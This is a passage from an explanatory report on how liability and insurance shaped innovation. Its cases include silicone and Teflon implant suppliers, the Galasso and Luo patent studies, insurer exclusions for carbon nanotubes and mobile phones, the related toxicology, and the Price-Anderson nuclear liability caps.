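Silicone breast implants brought a larger wave of lawsuits in the same years. Women blamed leaking silicone for joint pain and fatigue, and many believed it had given them autoimmune diseases. In 1992 the FDA took the implants off the market for most uses because the manufacturers had not shown that they were safe. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995 after a $4.25 billion settlement between the industry and the women failed. The women also sued Dow Corning's two parent companies, Dow Chemical and Corning, and other silicone suppliers, including General Electric and Union Carbide.

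In 1998 Dow Corning agreed to pay about $3.2 billion to settle the claims. A year later *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants*, a review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, found no convincing evidence that the implants caused immune disease or other systemic illness. It did find frequent local harm, including ruptures, infections and hardened scar tissue around the implants, that led many women to need more surgery. Dow Corning's settlement covered ruptures as well as systemic illness, so some of the money compensated women for harm the implants had caused.

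A more serious danger emerged later. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, anaplastic large cell lymphoma. By July 2019 it had counted 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide, and the manufacturer Allergan recalled its textured implants, which accounted for most of the cases. The lymphoma does not vindicate the earlier lawsuits, because it is a different disease. Doctors associate it with the rough surface of some implants, whether they contain silicone or salt water. In 1999 few doctors had any reason to look for it, and its later discovery shows that reassuring reports provide little evidence about rare diseases that usually take years to appear.

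### Why suppliers left the market

For about thirty years, large chemical companies had routinely sold materials to implant makers, with a warning like the one DuPont sent Homsy. The sales added little to their revenue. According to one industry report, the implant market for polymers, which include Teflon and silicone, was worth 0.005 percent of what suppliers earned from other industries.

After the lawsuits, DuPont refused to supply makers of permanent implants, which the industry defines as devices that stay in the body for more than 30 days. It still sold material for temporary implants and other medical equipment. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying permanent implants in 1992. In a survey for the implant makers' trade association, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to the industry, mainly because they feared product liability suits. Many of the rest wanted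 the buyer to promise to cover their legal costs and to prove in advance that it had the insurance and assets to do so. Some established chipmakers also refused to supply chips for implants, according to a Medtronic executive cited by Brookings.

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model in which a supplier sells one material to a small, risky market and a large, safe one. Suppose the most any buyer in the risky market would pay is $1 a unit, and demand falls steadily as the price rises. With no legal risk, the supplier's best price is 50 cents. If each unit carries an expected legal cost of 50 cents, the best price rises to 75 cents and sales fall by half. Once the expected legal cost exceeds $1, any price that covers it is too high to attract a buyer, so the supplier leaves the risky market. The supplier has little reason to cut its own research, because sales in the large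 market pay for it.

For a chemical company, refusing to sell to any implant maker is cheaper than selling only to the careful ones. The company does not know how hundreds of small customers process its material or which of them could pay if something went wrong, and finding out would cost more than the sales are worth. In 1994, implant makers told a Senate committee that in many cases no alternative supplier existed. Others described stockpiling what they could still buy, and said that the search for materials was taking money and staff away from new products.

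### Measuring the lost inventions

Executives who want legal protection have reason to exaggerate, so Galasso and Luo looked for the damage in patent records. Their main sample contains 46,645 American medical device patents, applied for between 1985 and 1995, in about 2,700 narrow technical categories. A program searched each patent for the name of an implantable device, such as a knee or a stent, together with a word like "implant" or "prosthesis". If at least 80 percent of the patents in a category matched, they counted it as an implant category. The implant categories, which the supply shortage affected, were the treated group, and all other medical devices were the control group. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers had separate problems.

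They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the gap between two groups before and after an event. Before 1990, the average implant category had 0.52 fewer patents a year than the average control category. After 1990, the control categories averaged 2.06 patents a year, so implant categories would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. They averaged about 0.98, which is 36 percent lower.

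The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together. They did so from 1985 to 1989, but a gap then opened, and by 1995 it was four times as large as in 1990. Companies moving research from implants to other devices would exaggerate the result, but the authors estimate that this explains at most 17 percent of it. The decline affected firms of every size, though the six largest suffered less, perhaps because they could afford to insure their suppliers. The most and least cited patents both declined in number. FDA applications for high-risk implants also fell by about half relative to those for other high-risk devices, on the authors' preferred estimate.

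Galasso and Luo compared American with foreign firms to separate the effect of the supply shortage from any effect of patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. A foreign company selling in the United States faced the same patients and courts, but it could more easily buy material from suppliers outside the country. Implant patents by American firms fell significantly more than those by foreign firms. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations.

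This is good evidence that the loss of suppliers mattered, although the timing is not perfect. Patents began to fall in 1990, when lawsuits against DuPont were only starting to multiply and Dow had not yet left the market. Research takes time to produce a patent, so a shortage of material can hardly explain the first part of the decline. The larger fall in later years fits much better.

Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in patents on the polymers used in implants, relative to other chemical patents, even at DuPont. The suppliers that patients sued kept innovating, while innovation fell among the implant makers that used to buy from them.

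### The 1998 law

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in August 1998 to bring the suppliers back. Under the act, a supplier is liable for harm from an implant only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet contract specifications. A supplier can ask a judge to dismiss a case before the main legal costs arise. The law does not cover the silicone in breast implants.

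Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, said that suppliers had never been found liable but feared defence costs far larger than their profits. Given the Oregon award, the U.S. Code's finding that courts had "very rarely" held them liable is more accurate. The Act addressed the cost of being sued more than the risk of losing. By 2016 suppliers had invoked it in five cases, all of which ended in their favour.

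Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices four or five years after the law passed. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence of the law's effect, because manufacturers had also spent those years finding new materials and offering suppliers better contracts. Patenting did not rise above its earlier level to make up for the decline, so the missing inventions were apparently lost and not just delayed.

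### When liability encourages innovation

The supplier case is unusual, because liability can also encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore studied large American manufacturers from 1980 to 1984 and found that liability encourages research until its cost becomes very high. Brookings notes that liability was more closely linked to research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to make them safer. But the study compared companies in a single period, and inventive companies may pay more for insurance because their products are new. Galasso and Luo avoided this problem in an earlier study of changes in state law. When states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, device patents fell, probably because doctors had less reason to want equipment that prevents mistakes.

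*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines companies that patients sued over the companies' own products. It follows 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. In that period, 16 of them faced 37 large groups of lawsuits with more than 215,000 individual cases. While litigation was active, typically for about seven years, the defendant was about 40 percent less likely to introduce a new product in the same narrow category. Competitors in that category slowed down about half as much. The paper finds no decline in other categories, even closely related ones, and the defendants recovered by about the second year after the litigation ended.

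The firms did not patent less during the lawsuits, and they filed more patents related to safety. Devices they introduced during or after the litigation also had fewer reports of injury and death. The study lacked data on how many patients used each device, so some of the drop in reports could reflect lower sales. Still, both measures suggest that lawsuits against manufacturers lead to some safer products.

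From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let some manufacturers report device problems through a little-known system whose reports it did not publish, and 5.8 million reports accumulated there. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely but the hidden ones did not. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by keeping reports of problems from the public, without improving the device. Industry insiders told the researchers that companies used the system to save work, and the researchers found no sign in the data that companies used it to hide the most serious cases.

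The two studies by Galasso and Luo differ mainly in how the company facing lawsuits could respond. A device maker can redesign its product and earn money from the safer version. DuPont could not redesign a jaw disc, and making Teflon safer for jaws would have meant inventing a different material for a market worth almost nothing to it. Viscusi and Moore's distinction between moderate and very high liability also fits if one measures liability against the revenue at stake. DuPont could easily afford $40 million, but that was far more than it could earn from selling a few thousand dollars' worth of Teflon.

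### Protecting the company and protecting the patient

DuPont's refusal to supply Vitek did little to help patients with jaw problems. *Serious Problems with Proplast-Coated TMJ Implant* (1990), an FDA safety alert to surgeons, reports that distribution of the discs ended in June 1988. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek 17 months later. The wider ban was also poorly targeted, since it applied to every permanent implant regardless of its safety record.

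The disclaimers had a similar weakness. DuPont used them to warn Homsy of a danger he already knew about and disputed, and they helped DuPont in court. The patients never saw them, and the instructions supplied with the first discs did not mention fragments. DuPont's experts had doubts in 1986, and a message to surgeons then might have prevented some operations. But those experts were not studying Vitek's patients, and Vitek had more evidence about the disc. The law also gave DuPont a reason to stay out of the disc's development, because a supplier that helps to shape a product may become liable for it. The 1998 Act left that incentive in place by protecting suppliers that take no part in designing or testing the implant.

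Device makers can also protect themselves in ways that leave patients worse off. Galasso and Luo found that new products stayed scarce for as long as the lawsuits lasted, whether a few years or more than seven. If companies had only needed time to develop something safer, new products should have started to reappear before the longest cases ended. They suspect that device firms, like the car engineers mentioned earlier, feared that lawyers would use an improved design against them. Meanwhile, doctors may have kept using the older device.

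Some patients must have benefited when suppliers withdrew, because some of the implants that companies abandoned would have failed. Vitek's disc, too, was a new invention that surgeons liked, and it would have counted as progress in a tally of patents. Galasso and Luo estimate, from four common types of device, that the missing implants cost the United States between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year, but they did not fully subtract the harm that failed devices would have done. Their estimate is therefore too uncertain to settle whether patients lost overall. Patients probably did, because a shortage of material stops good implants along with bad ones, and nobody had tested the abandoned devices to see which were good.

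## Carbon nanotubes and mobile phones: insurers' search for a second asbestos

DuPont stopped supplying implant makers after hundreds of patients had sued it, but some insurers wanted to withdraw from carbon nanotubes and mobile phones before anyone had proved an injury. They had in mind asbestos, which *Nanotechnology and Insurance* (Maynard, 2011) still listed among the losses that had threatened Lloyd's. By the mid-1990s insurers were spending much of their time guessing at the next great liability, according to Howden Spear Gulland's *Electromagnetic fields problems posed for surveyors valuers and engineers*. Electromagnetic fields from cables, pylons and appliances were then a favourite candidate, and nanotechnology followed about ten years later.

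### The first warnings about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means engineering materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Materials often behave differently at that size, partly because they have far more surface for their volume, and reactions happen at the surface. A cube one centimetre wide has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. The same cube cut into cubes one nanometre wide would have a total surface area of about 6,000 square metres, roughly the area of a football pitch.

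Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, published a long report on nanotechnology in May 2004. One trade article about it was headlined *Nanotechnology The Next Asbestos?* (PropertyCasualty360), but Swiss Re itself was more careful. It said that nanotubes were only a small part of the nanomaterials then in production, and thought the other particles deserved closer scrutiny. In a table comparing asbestos with nanotechnology, it noted that both risks had spread around the world and could produce long series of claims, but that asbestos was a defined substance that caused cancer, while "nanotechnology" covered many substances whose risks were unknown. Annabelle Hett, a risk expert at the company, said in Insurance Journal's *Swiss Re Reports on Nanotechnology Insurance Perspectives* that there was too little research to tell whether nanoparticles posed a threat. Swiss Re also reprinted Gee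 and Greenberg's chronology of asbestos warnings, including the doubtful story about the insurers of 1918.

Lloyd's asked in *Nanotechnology* (2007) whether nanoparticles could cause chronic disease like asbestosis and answered that "we simply do not know." It had mixed evidence on nanotubes. They had inflamed and scarred the lungs in one animal study, and several reviews had called them potentially toxic to humans, but other studies had found no harm.

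Both organisations advised insurers to consider claims-made policies, which cover only claims made during the policy period. Lloyd's also suggested an aggregate limit, which caps the total a policy pays for all claims. Suppose an insurer sells a nanotube factory occurrence policies, which cover harm that occurs during the policy period even if the claim comes later. It does this for twenty years, and each policy pays up to $1 million per worker with no overall cap. If 200 workers later fall ill and a court awards each of them $1 million, the insurer owes $200 million, even if it stopped insuring the factory long before. With claims-made policies and an aggregate limit of $5 million, it owes at most $5 million for the year in which the claims arrive, and it can then refuse to renew. The factory must pay the other $195 million, and if it can't, the workers don't receive that money. This advice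 would have saved Lloyd's a great deal of money on asbestos, but it would not have prevented any of the disease.

### Why a fibre's shape matters

Nanotubes are made of carbon, like graphite, and nobody had much reason to think the element itself was poisonous. But asbestos fibres do harm mainly because of their shape and durability, rather than by acting as an ordinary poison.

A particle's thickness mostly determines how far it travels into the lungs, because a thin fibre tends to line up with the flow of air. A thin fibre 20 micrometres long (a fiftieth of a millimetre) can therefore reach the smallest air sacs, while a round grain 20 micrometres wide would usually stick in the nose or throat. Immune cells called macrophages then try to swallow the fibre. A macrophage can enclose a 5-micrometre fibre and carry it away, but it cannot close around a 20-micrometre one. Instead, it spills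 the chemicals meant to destroy the fibre into the surrounding tissue, which toxicologists call frustrated phagocytosis. More cells arrive and fail in the same way, and years of inflammation can scar the lung and help to start a cancer.

Some fibres reach the membrane around the lungs, where mesothelioma begins. Fluid there drains through tiny pores and carries short fibres out with it, but long ones get stuck.

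A long fibre is much less dangerous if it dissolves or snaps, because macrophages can clear the pieces. To be dangerous, it must also be stiff, because a long, floppy thread curls into a ball, which the body treats as a compact particle. The stiffness of a solid rod rises with the fourth power of its thickness, so doubling the thickness makes it sixteen times as hard to bend. Hollow nanotubes also tend to get stiffer as they get thicker, so thick multi-walled tubes, which consist of several cylinders one inside another, are more likely to form needles than thin single-walled tubes, which usually clump together.

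Other mineral fibres can cause disease by this mechanism. Erionite, which has fibres similar to those of asbestos, caused extraordinarily high rates of mesothelioma in a few villages in central Turkey where people lived among rock that contained it. So there was a physical reason to worry about nanotubes that were long, stiff and durable. That reason does not apply to transistors or silver-coated refrigerator linings, though both count as nanotechnology.

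### The 2008 mouse experiment

Poland, Duffin, Kinloch and several colleagues tested the idea directly in *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity* (2008), the Edinburgh study that McCleary cited. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdominal cavities of mice, because the membrane that lines the abdomen is the same kind as the one around the lungs and is easier to reach. Two samples contained many long, straight nanotubes, and two contained short or tangled ones. Other mice received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres, or carbon black, a fine soot with no fibres in it. The team examined some animals after a day and others after a week.

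The long nanotubes and the long asbestos caused inflammation within a day and granulomas (small knots of immune cells) within a week. The short asbestos, the tangled nanotubes and the soot did little. Carbon itself was therefore an unlikely cause, since the soot and all four nanotube samples should then have done damage. So was the chemistry of asbestos, which should have made both asbestos samples harmful and left the nanotubes harmless. The harmful samples were those with many fibres longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres, as the theory of frustrated phagocytosis predicts.

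Poland and colleagues called their work a pilot study. It showed that some nanotubes could behave like asbestos once they reached the membrane, but because the researchers injected the tubes, it did not test whether inhaled ones would get there in harmful numbers. A week was also far too short for a cancer to develop. The dose was heavy, too. For a 20-gram mouse, 50 micrograms is equivalent by weight to 175 milligrams in a 70-kilogram person, all delivered at once.

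### An exclusion for nanotechnology "in any form"

The paper appeared in May 2008. In September the Continental Western Insurance Group, an American insurer, announced that from 15 November it would no longer cover injury or damage from "nanotubes or nanotechnology in any form." Continental Western belonged to W.R. Berkley, McCleary's employer, which has since proposed a similarly broad exclusion for AI.

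*Insurance Company Will Exclude Nanotubes And Nanotechnology From Coverage* (Bergeson, 2008) reports that the insurer said nanotubes looked like asbestos fibres and might cause similar illness. The insurer said it was "all too aware" of what had happened to companies involved with asbestos, and it did not think it prudent to insure risks that nobody could yet measure. The exclusion applied to general liability policies and to those for garages, hauliers and business cars.

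Critics objected mainly to the definitions. The exclusion defined nanotechnology as engineering at a molecular or atomic level, which could describe much of modern chemistry and electronics. Its definition of nanotubes included hollow cylinders of carbon fibre, and Technology Law Source, a legal blog, pointed out that this would cover a fishing rod. Read literally, the exclusion might have left a shop uninsured if such a rod injured a customer's eye. The blog added that scientists had mostly confined their warnings to long, needle-like tubes. According to a newsletter reproduced in *One Insurer Excludes Nanotechnology from Policies* (Jim, 2008), the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, complained that the wording could affect almost any business and that only particular products have risks.

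Denison welcomed the exclusion in *Giving new meaning to the phrase "Insuring the safety of nanomaterials"*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning organisation. He wrote that insurers were once again giving an early warning, and he hoped this would help win more government money for safety research.

The critics were right that the exclusion had little basis in the evidence. Continental Western did have a practical difficulty, because a garage owner cannot tell an insurer how long the fibres in a car part are. It also argued that excluding this one risk would let it keep insuring companies that used nanotechnology against their other risks. But it could have limited the exclusion to making and handling loose nanotubes, where any danger lay.

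The company took the notice and its supporting documents off its website on the day a news service reported them. It is unclear whether the company also dropped the exclusion. Three months later, Vorys' *Nanotechnology Excluded from Insurance* (2008), a law firm's alert to clients, treated the exclusion as having taken effect.

Law360's *Evolving Insurance Coverage For Nanotechnology Risks* (2016), by two lawyers at Covington & Burling, found that such exclusions had not become widespread among insurers. Most insurers were waiting and relying on their existing policy wording. They might argue that stray nanomaterials were pollution, which most general policies already excluded. An insurer might not even ask about nanomaterials unless making them was the customer's main business.

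A separate market for nanotechnology cover barely developed either. A presentation by another law firm, Porter Wright (2009), had listed the option of excluding nanotechnology and then selling limited cover for it. Lexington Insurance launched a policy called NanoShield in 2010, and six years later it was still the only one of its kind. It covered bodily injury on much the same terms as an ordinary policy, but only on a claims-made basis, and it capped cover for the cost of recalling products at $100,000. Law360 suggested that a large company might be better protected if it kept its ordinary policy, since courts usually interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour.

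By 2016 nanotechnology had produced hardly any litigation. The first documented case of a worker harmed by a nanomaterial, published in 2014, involved nickel powder and apparently led to no lawsuit. Some patients with metal hip joints argued that wear had released nanoscale cobalt into their bodies, but those joints weren't designed with nanotechnology. No insurer appears to have reported paying for a disease caused by carbon nanotubes. This is mildly reassuring at best, because few people worked with nanotubes before the 2000s and mesothelioma appears about 40 years after exposure to asbestos.

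### What later tests found

Toxicologists could fill some of the gaps in the mouse experiment with longer animal studies, without waiting for workers to fall ill. In a study published in 2016, a Japanese team led by Tatsuya Kasai exposed rats to air containing MWCNT-7, a thick, stiff multi-walled nanotube, for six hours a day, five days a week, over two years. Lung cancers became significantly more common in males at 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre of air and in females at 2 milligrams. No rat developed mesothelioma. A year later, a British team led by Tatyana Chernova placed long nanotubes directly in the chest cavities of mice, and some developed mesothelioma. Long nanotubes can therefore cause the disease if they reach the membrane lining the chest cavity, but it remains uncertain whether enough of them get there when inhaled. On present evidence, lung cancer may be the greater concern.

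In 2014, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified MWCNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans and concluded that the evidence was too weak to classify any other nanotube. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee later supported treating multi-walled tubes as presumed human carcinogens if they are at least 30 nanometres thick and 5 micrometres long. Those limits follow from the fibre mechanism, and Continental Western could have used similar ones.

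In 2013 NIOSH, the American institute for occupational safety, recommended that workers breathe air with no more than 1 microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre, about the least that its method could reliably measure. This is a two-hundredth of the lowest concentration that caused cancers in Kasai's rats. The legal limit for fine dust of synthetic graphite, which some suppliers had treated as equivalent to nanotubes, is 5,000 times NIOSH's figure. Employers are not required to follow NIOSH's recommendation. A later study of 108 workers at 12 American sites linked higher exposure to some early signs of inflammation, but it was too small and too short to assess cancer risk.

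The comparison with asbestos was sound for the hazard of some nanotubes, but it has held up less well for the response to early warnings. Britain introduced its first rules on asbestos dust 33 years after Lucy Deane's report, when many workers were already ill. NIOSH published its recommendation on nanotubes five years after the mouse experiment, when nobody was known to have died from exposure to them.

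### Lloyd's and the mobile phone

Canadian Underwriter's *Lloyds preparing for personal injury related to cell phone use* (2007) reported that Lloyd's was already thinking about lawsuits over mobile phones in October 2007. Phones send and receive microwaves, and the head absorbs some of the energy when a user holds a phone to the ear. Lloyd's *Electromagnetic fields from mobile phones* (2010) reports that there were more than 4.3 billion mobile connections worldwide by June 2009.

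In its paper on mobile phones, Lloyd's wrote that a "large bulk" of research showed they did not cause cancer, although there were too few long-term data to be certain (quoted in Canadian Underwriter, 2010). It thought insurers were unlikely to have to pay for injuries as the science stood. But it called the comparison with asbestos "obvious". If phones did cause cancer, the disease might take decades to appear, and a few court cases could then quickly change insurers' liability. Lloyd's noted that an estimate of future British asbestos claims had recently doubled, from £4 billion to £8 billion.

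The comparison between phones and asbestos depends on whether phones cause harm. A long latency would make harm hard to detect, but it does not make harm any likelier. Lloyd's identified no physical feature of phones comparable to the fibre length that links nanotubes to asbestos. The radiation from phones can heat tissue slightly, and safety limits exist to prevent that. A single photon of this radiation has hundreds of thousands of times too little energy to break a chemical bond, which is how X-rays damage DNA. Some laboratories have reported effects that heating does not explain, such as broken strands of DNA, but scientists have not agreed on how these would lead to a tumour.

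Lloyd's did notice a difference that matters in court. Asbestos causes nearly all mesothelioma, so the diagnosis is strong evidence of the cause, whereas a brain tumour in a phone user could have other causes, many of them unknown. If exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by R, it is responsible for (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed people. Asbestos alone multiplies the risk of lung cancer by five, so it accounts for 80 percent of lung cancers in non-smokers who worked with it. A claimant who must show that the product more likely than not caused the illness usually needs an R above two.

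Suppose that 6 in 100,000 people develop a brain tumour each year and that phones raise the risk by a tenth. Among four billion users, phones would cause 24,000 extra tumours a year. But the relative risk would be only 1.1, so the chance that a phone had caused any particular patient's tumour would be about 9 percent, and almost every patient should lose in court. A very large harm could therefore cost insurers little in damages.

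### Exclusions and lawsuits over phones

Campaigners used insurers' caution about phones to support their case. In 2010 the cancer specialist Devra Davis wrote that many insurers no longer covered health damage from phones, and a Canadian broadcaster quoted two unnamed brokers who said about 60 percent of underwriters refused such cover. Canadian Underwriter's *Cellular Risk* (2010) tried to confirm this but could not. The only public refusal it found was from Stirling, a Lloyd's underwriting syndicate, in 1999. The broker Marsh knew of a few exclusions in Canada, most of them negotiable.

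Some insurers did adopt exclusions. StrategicRISK reported, apparently in the early 2000s, that some were removing electromagnetic fields from pollution policies. In 2015 the London firm CFC Underwriting was excluding illness from long-term exposure to radiation such as that from phones, according to Jon Eakes' *Lloyds of London bails out of the cell phone health debate*. The title presents one firm's policy wording as the position of the whole market. Swiss Re's 2013 list of emerging risks, which the campaign blog EMF Refugee (2014) circulated, rated the possible impact of such claims as "high". That rating reflects the potential cost of claims and gives little indication of their likelihood.

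Exclusions of this kind can cover harms far removed from the danger that prompted them. FAnews describes how an American court enforced one against a company called Hammond, although it appeared under the heading "radioactive matter exclusion". Hammond argued that the wording was so broad that it would bar even claims for sunburn or microwave burns. According to Adams & Adams' *Policy Wording Matters*, the court replied that this was what the policy's plain terms meant.

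Lawsuits over phones began without proof of harm. In two groups of American cases, *Murray v. Motorola* and *Farina v. Nokia*, users alleged that manufacturers had known of studies showing dangerous effects. Appeal courts ruled in 2009 and 2010 that the federal communications regulator, not juries, should decide how much radiation is safe. The *Murray* court made an exception for phones that predated the 1996 federal standards or breached them. In Italy, however, a businessman with a brain tumour won workers' compensation in December 2009 after years of constant phone use for work.

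The manufacturers asked their insurers to pay for lawyers, but several refused, arguing that the suits did not properly allege any bodily injury. Appeal courts in Texas and Louisiana ruled against the insurers. Canadian Underwriter names Zurich, Trinity Universal and Federal among those that had to provide a defence. An insurer's duty to defend generally depends on what a lawsuit alleges, so a weak claim can cost the insurer money even if it fails. The comparison with asbestos liability was right about phones to that limited extent, but nothing like the asbestos litigation followed.

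### The evidence on phones since 2010

Interphone, a study of brain tumours in 13 countries, reported in 2010 that phone users had no higher risk overall, but that the tenth of users with the most hours of calls had a 40 percent higher risk of glioma, a common type of brain cancer. The researchers doubted this second result because some patients had reported implausibly long hours on the phone. Even if the result were correct, phones would have caused only 29 percent of the gliomas among the heaviest users.

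Largely because of such findings, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified this radiation as possibly carcinogenic in 2011. It gave the nanotube MWCNT-7 the same label three years later, but the label alone is misleading because the evidence differed. The agency had sufficient evidence that MWCNT-7 caused cancer in animals but no useful evidence from people, while the evidence for phones was limited in both animals and people.

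In 2024 a team led by Ken Karipidis, of Australia's radiation protection agency, published a review commissioned by the World Health Organization. It combined 63 papers from 22 countries and found no increase in glioma or several other head tumours among phone users, including those who had used phones for ten years or more. The team rated its confidence as moderate because many of the studies asked patients to remember their past calls. A companion review of animal experiments, published in 2025, however, concluded with high confidence that radio-frequency radiation had caused two kinds of tumour in animals. Much of that evidence came from an American experiment that exposed rats' whole bodies for nine hours a day over two years, and the exposed rats lived longer than the unexposed ones.

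The human evidence should count for more here. Billions of people have used mobile phones, many for over twenty years, and brain tumour rates have stayed roughly flat in countries with good cancer records. A risk on the scale of asbestos would almost certainly have shown up by now, though a very small risk, or one that takes forty years to appear, could still be hidden.

### How often such warnings are false

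In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to count false alarms. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (a 67 percent probability) that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

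*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, describes the results. It is by Hansen and Tickner, who both worked on the study. About a third of the cases were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including mobile phones, it was not yet clear whether the risk was real. Some alarms, such as the claim that coffee causes cancer of the pancreas, had never led to regulation. In other cases the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the dispute was about whether a remedy would create a new risk. The four false alarms were a corn disease in 1971, the feared return of swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, and irradiated food. The chapter concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent precaution.

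The numbers cannot support so broad a conclusion. Most of the 88 cases came from a small number of publications, several of them by critics of regulation. All 88 were warnings that somebody had already called an overreaction, so they do not represent warnings in general. The figure of four in 88 measures how often such accusations met a strict test, not how often warnings turn out to be wrong. The undecided cases also count against the critics, although some will probably prove to be false alarms. Counting only the four confirmed false alarms and the roughly thirty confirmed risks raises the share of false alarms from under 5 percent to about 12 percent.

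In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) made the more basic objection that the study had labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and disputed statistical links as proven causes. With these criteria, researchers would find few false alarms even if there were many.

The study is even less helpful about companies because Hansen and Tickner counted only government action, though they acknowledge that public concern can make a firm abandon an activity for fear of liability. Their results could not have included DuPont's withdrawal from implants or Continental Western's exclusion. They would also leave out most of the alarm over phones, which few governments restricted. If scientists proved that phones were safe, the case might simply move from the undecided group to the unregulated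 one.

### A tested mechanism and a shared uncertainty

Saccharin is the most useful of the four false alarms for judging nanotubes. Congress required a warning label in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that it did so through a process that appears irrelevant to humans. The same objection to Kasai's rat results would be weaker, because long, durable mineral fibres are already known to cause cancer in people, as the cases of the asbestos insulators and the Turkish villagers showed. The open questions are mostly which nanotubes behave this way and how much of them workers breathe.

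In 2004 the comparison between nanotubes and asbestos was also little more than a likeness. It became useful because it led to a testable prediction, that long tubes would do more damage than tangled tubes or soot. If all three had done equal damage, the asbestos explanation would have been wrong. The comparison between phones and asbestos implied only that any harm might appear late and cost a great deal. No experiment could refute that, and the same is true of almost any new product that people use for years.

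Companies could also use the fibre mechanism to decide what precautions to take. A manufacturer can choose shorter or more tangled tubes, keep the powder in sealed equipment, or supply it already bound in resin. Insurers can ask about these precautions and charge safer factories less. In 2010 a group of insurers' chief risk officers recommended much the same approach, according to Insurance Journal. They advised insurers to find out how each client handles nanotubes, consider the product's whole life, and fit the terms to the individual risk. A phone maker that took the asbestos comparison seriously could reduce its phones' emissions, but it could not tell whether this had made anyone safer.

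## Nuclear power and childhood vaccines: when companies sought limits on liability

An insurer that refused to cover nanotubes or phones lost a few customers, and the public barely noticed. A refusal matters more when the government badly wants the product. In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors, and in the 1980s it needed them to keep making a vaccine against whooping cough. Both times companies said they could not bear the risk of lawsuits, and Congress passed a law to protect them.

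### The uninsured part of a reactor accident

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. While it was considering whether to protect them from liability, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how much harm the worst accident could do, and Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in 1957. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a hypothetical accident in which a reactor suddenly loses its coolant, and then both the emergency cooling and the containment fail. It could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* reports that it could also injure 43,000 people, and that a 1965 update raised the possible deaths to 45,000.

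The laboratory did the work for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The official summary, the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, calls such a catastrophe extremely unlikely. But that judgement rested on a poll of experts, because nobody had enough experience running reactors to calculate a probability.

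Insurers could cover very little of such a loss. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses reactors, no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million of coverage. In 1956 insurers formed a pool for reactors and offered $60 million, which was unusually large but less than 1 percent of the property damage in the Brookhaven estimate.

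A company could believe that its reactor was very safe and still be unable to insure it. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $7 billion accident. The average cost is only $7,000 a year, which any utility could afford. But an insurer that charged that amount for each of 50 reactors would collect $350,000 a year and need 20,000 years of premiums to pay for one accident. The insurer also could not check the one-in-a-million figure against past claims, the way a car insurer can check its estimates.

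At the hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and makers of reactor parts said they would not take part in nuclear power unless Congress limited their liability. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Supreme Court, later called this a "categorical unwillingness." The parts makers feared that victims would sue the supplier with the most money, the same worry that later drove DuPont out of implants.

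### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the bill

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. It required each operator to buy all the private insurance available, which was then $60 million. As a backstop, the government promised to pay the next $500 million in losses, and nobody in the industry was liable for anything beyond the combined $560 million. James Ramey, the committee's executive director, proposed the $500 million figure as a compromise between people who wanted the government to cover everything and people who wanted it to cover nothing. The figure did not come from the Brookhaven estimate.

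In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pooled payment by the industry. If the cost of an accident exceeded the private insurance, every operator of a large reactor would owe up to $5 million per reactor. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so the pool could raise $400 million. Private insurance added $160 million, for a total of $560 million, and the government no longer had to cover large reactors. It still covers small reactors and those at universities.

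Congress had left the cap at $560 million for all that time, while inflation reduced its value by about 70 percent. In 1986 the General Accounting Office (GAO) estimated that a catastrophic accident could cost up to $15 billion. By then the limit was $665 million, which would cover the worst accident at only 4 percent of plants, according to GAO's *Financial Consequences of a Nuclear Power Plant Accident*. In 1988 Congress raised the pooled payment to $63 million per reactor and linked it to inflation.

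The current figures come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025:

| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Pooled payment by operators | None | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
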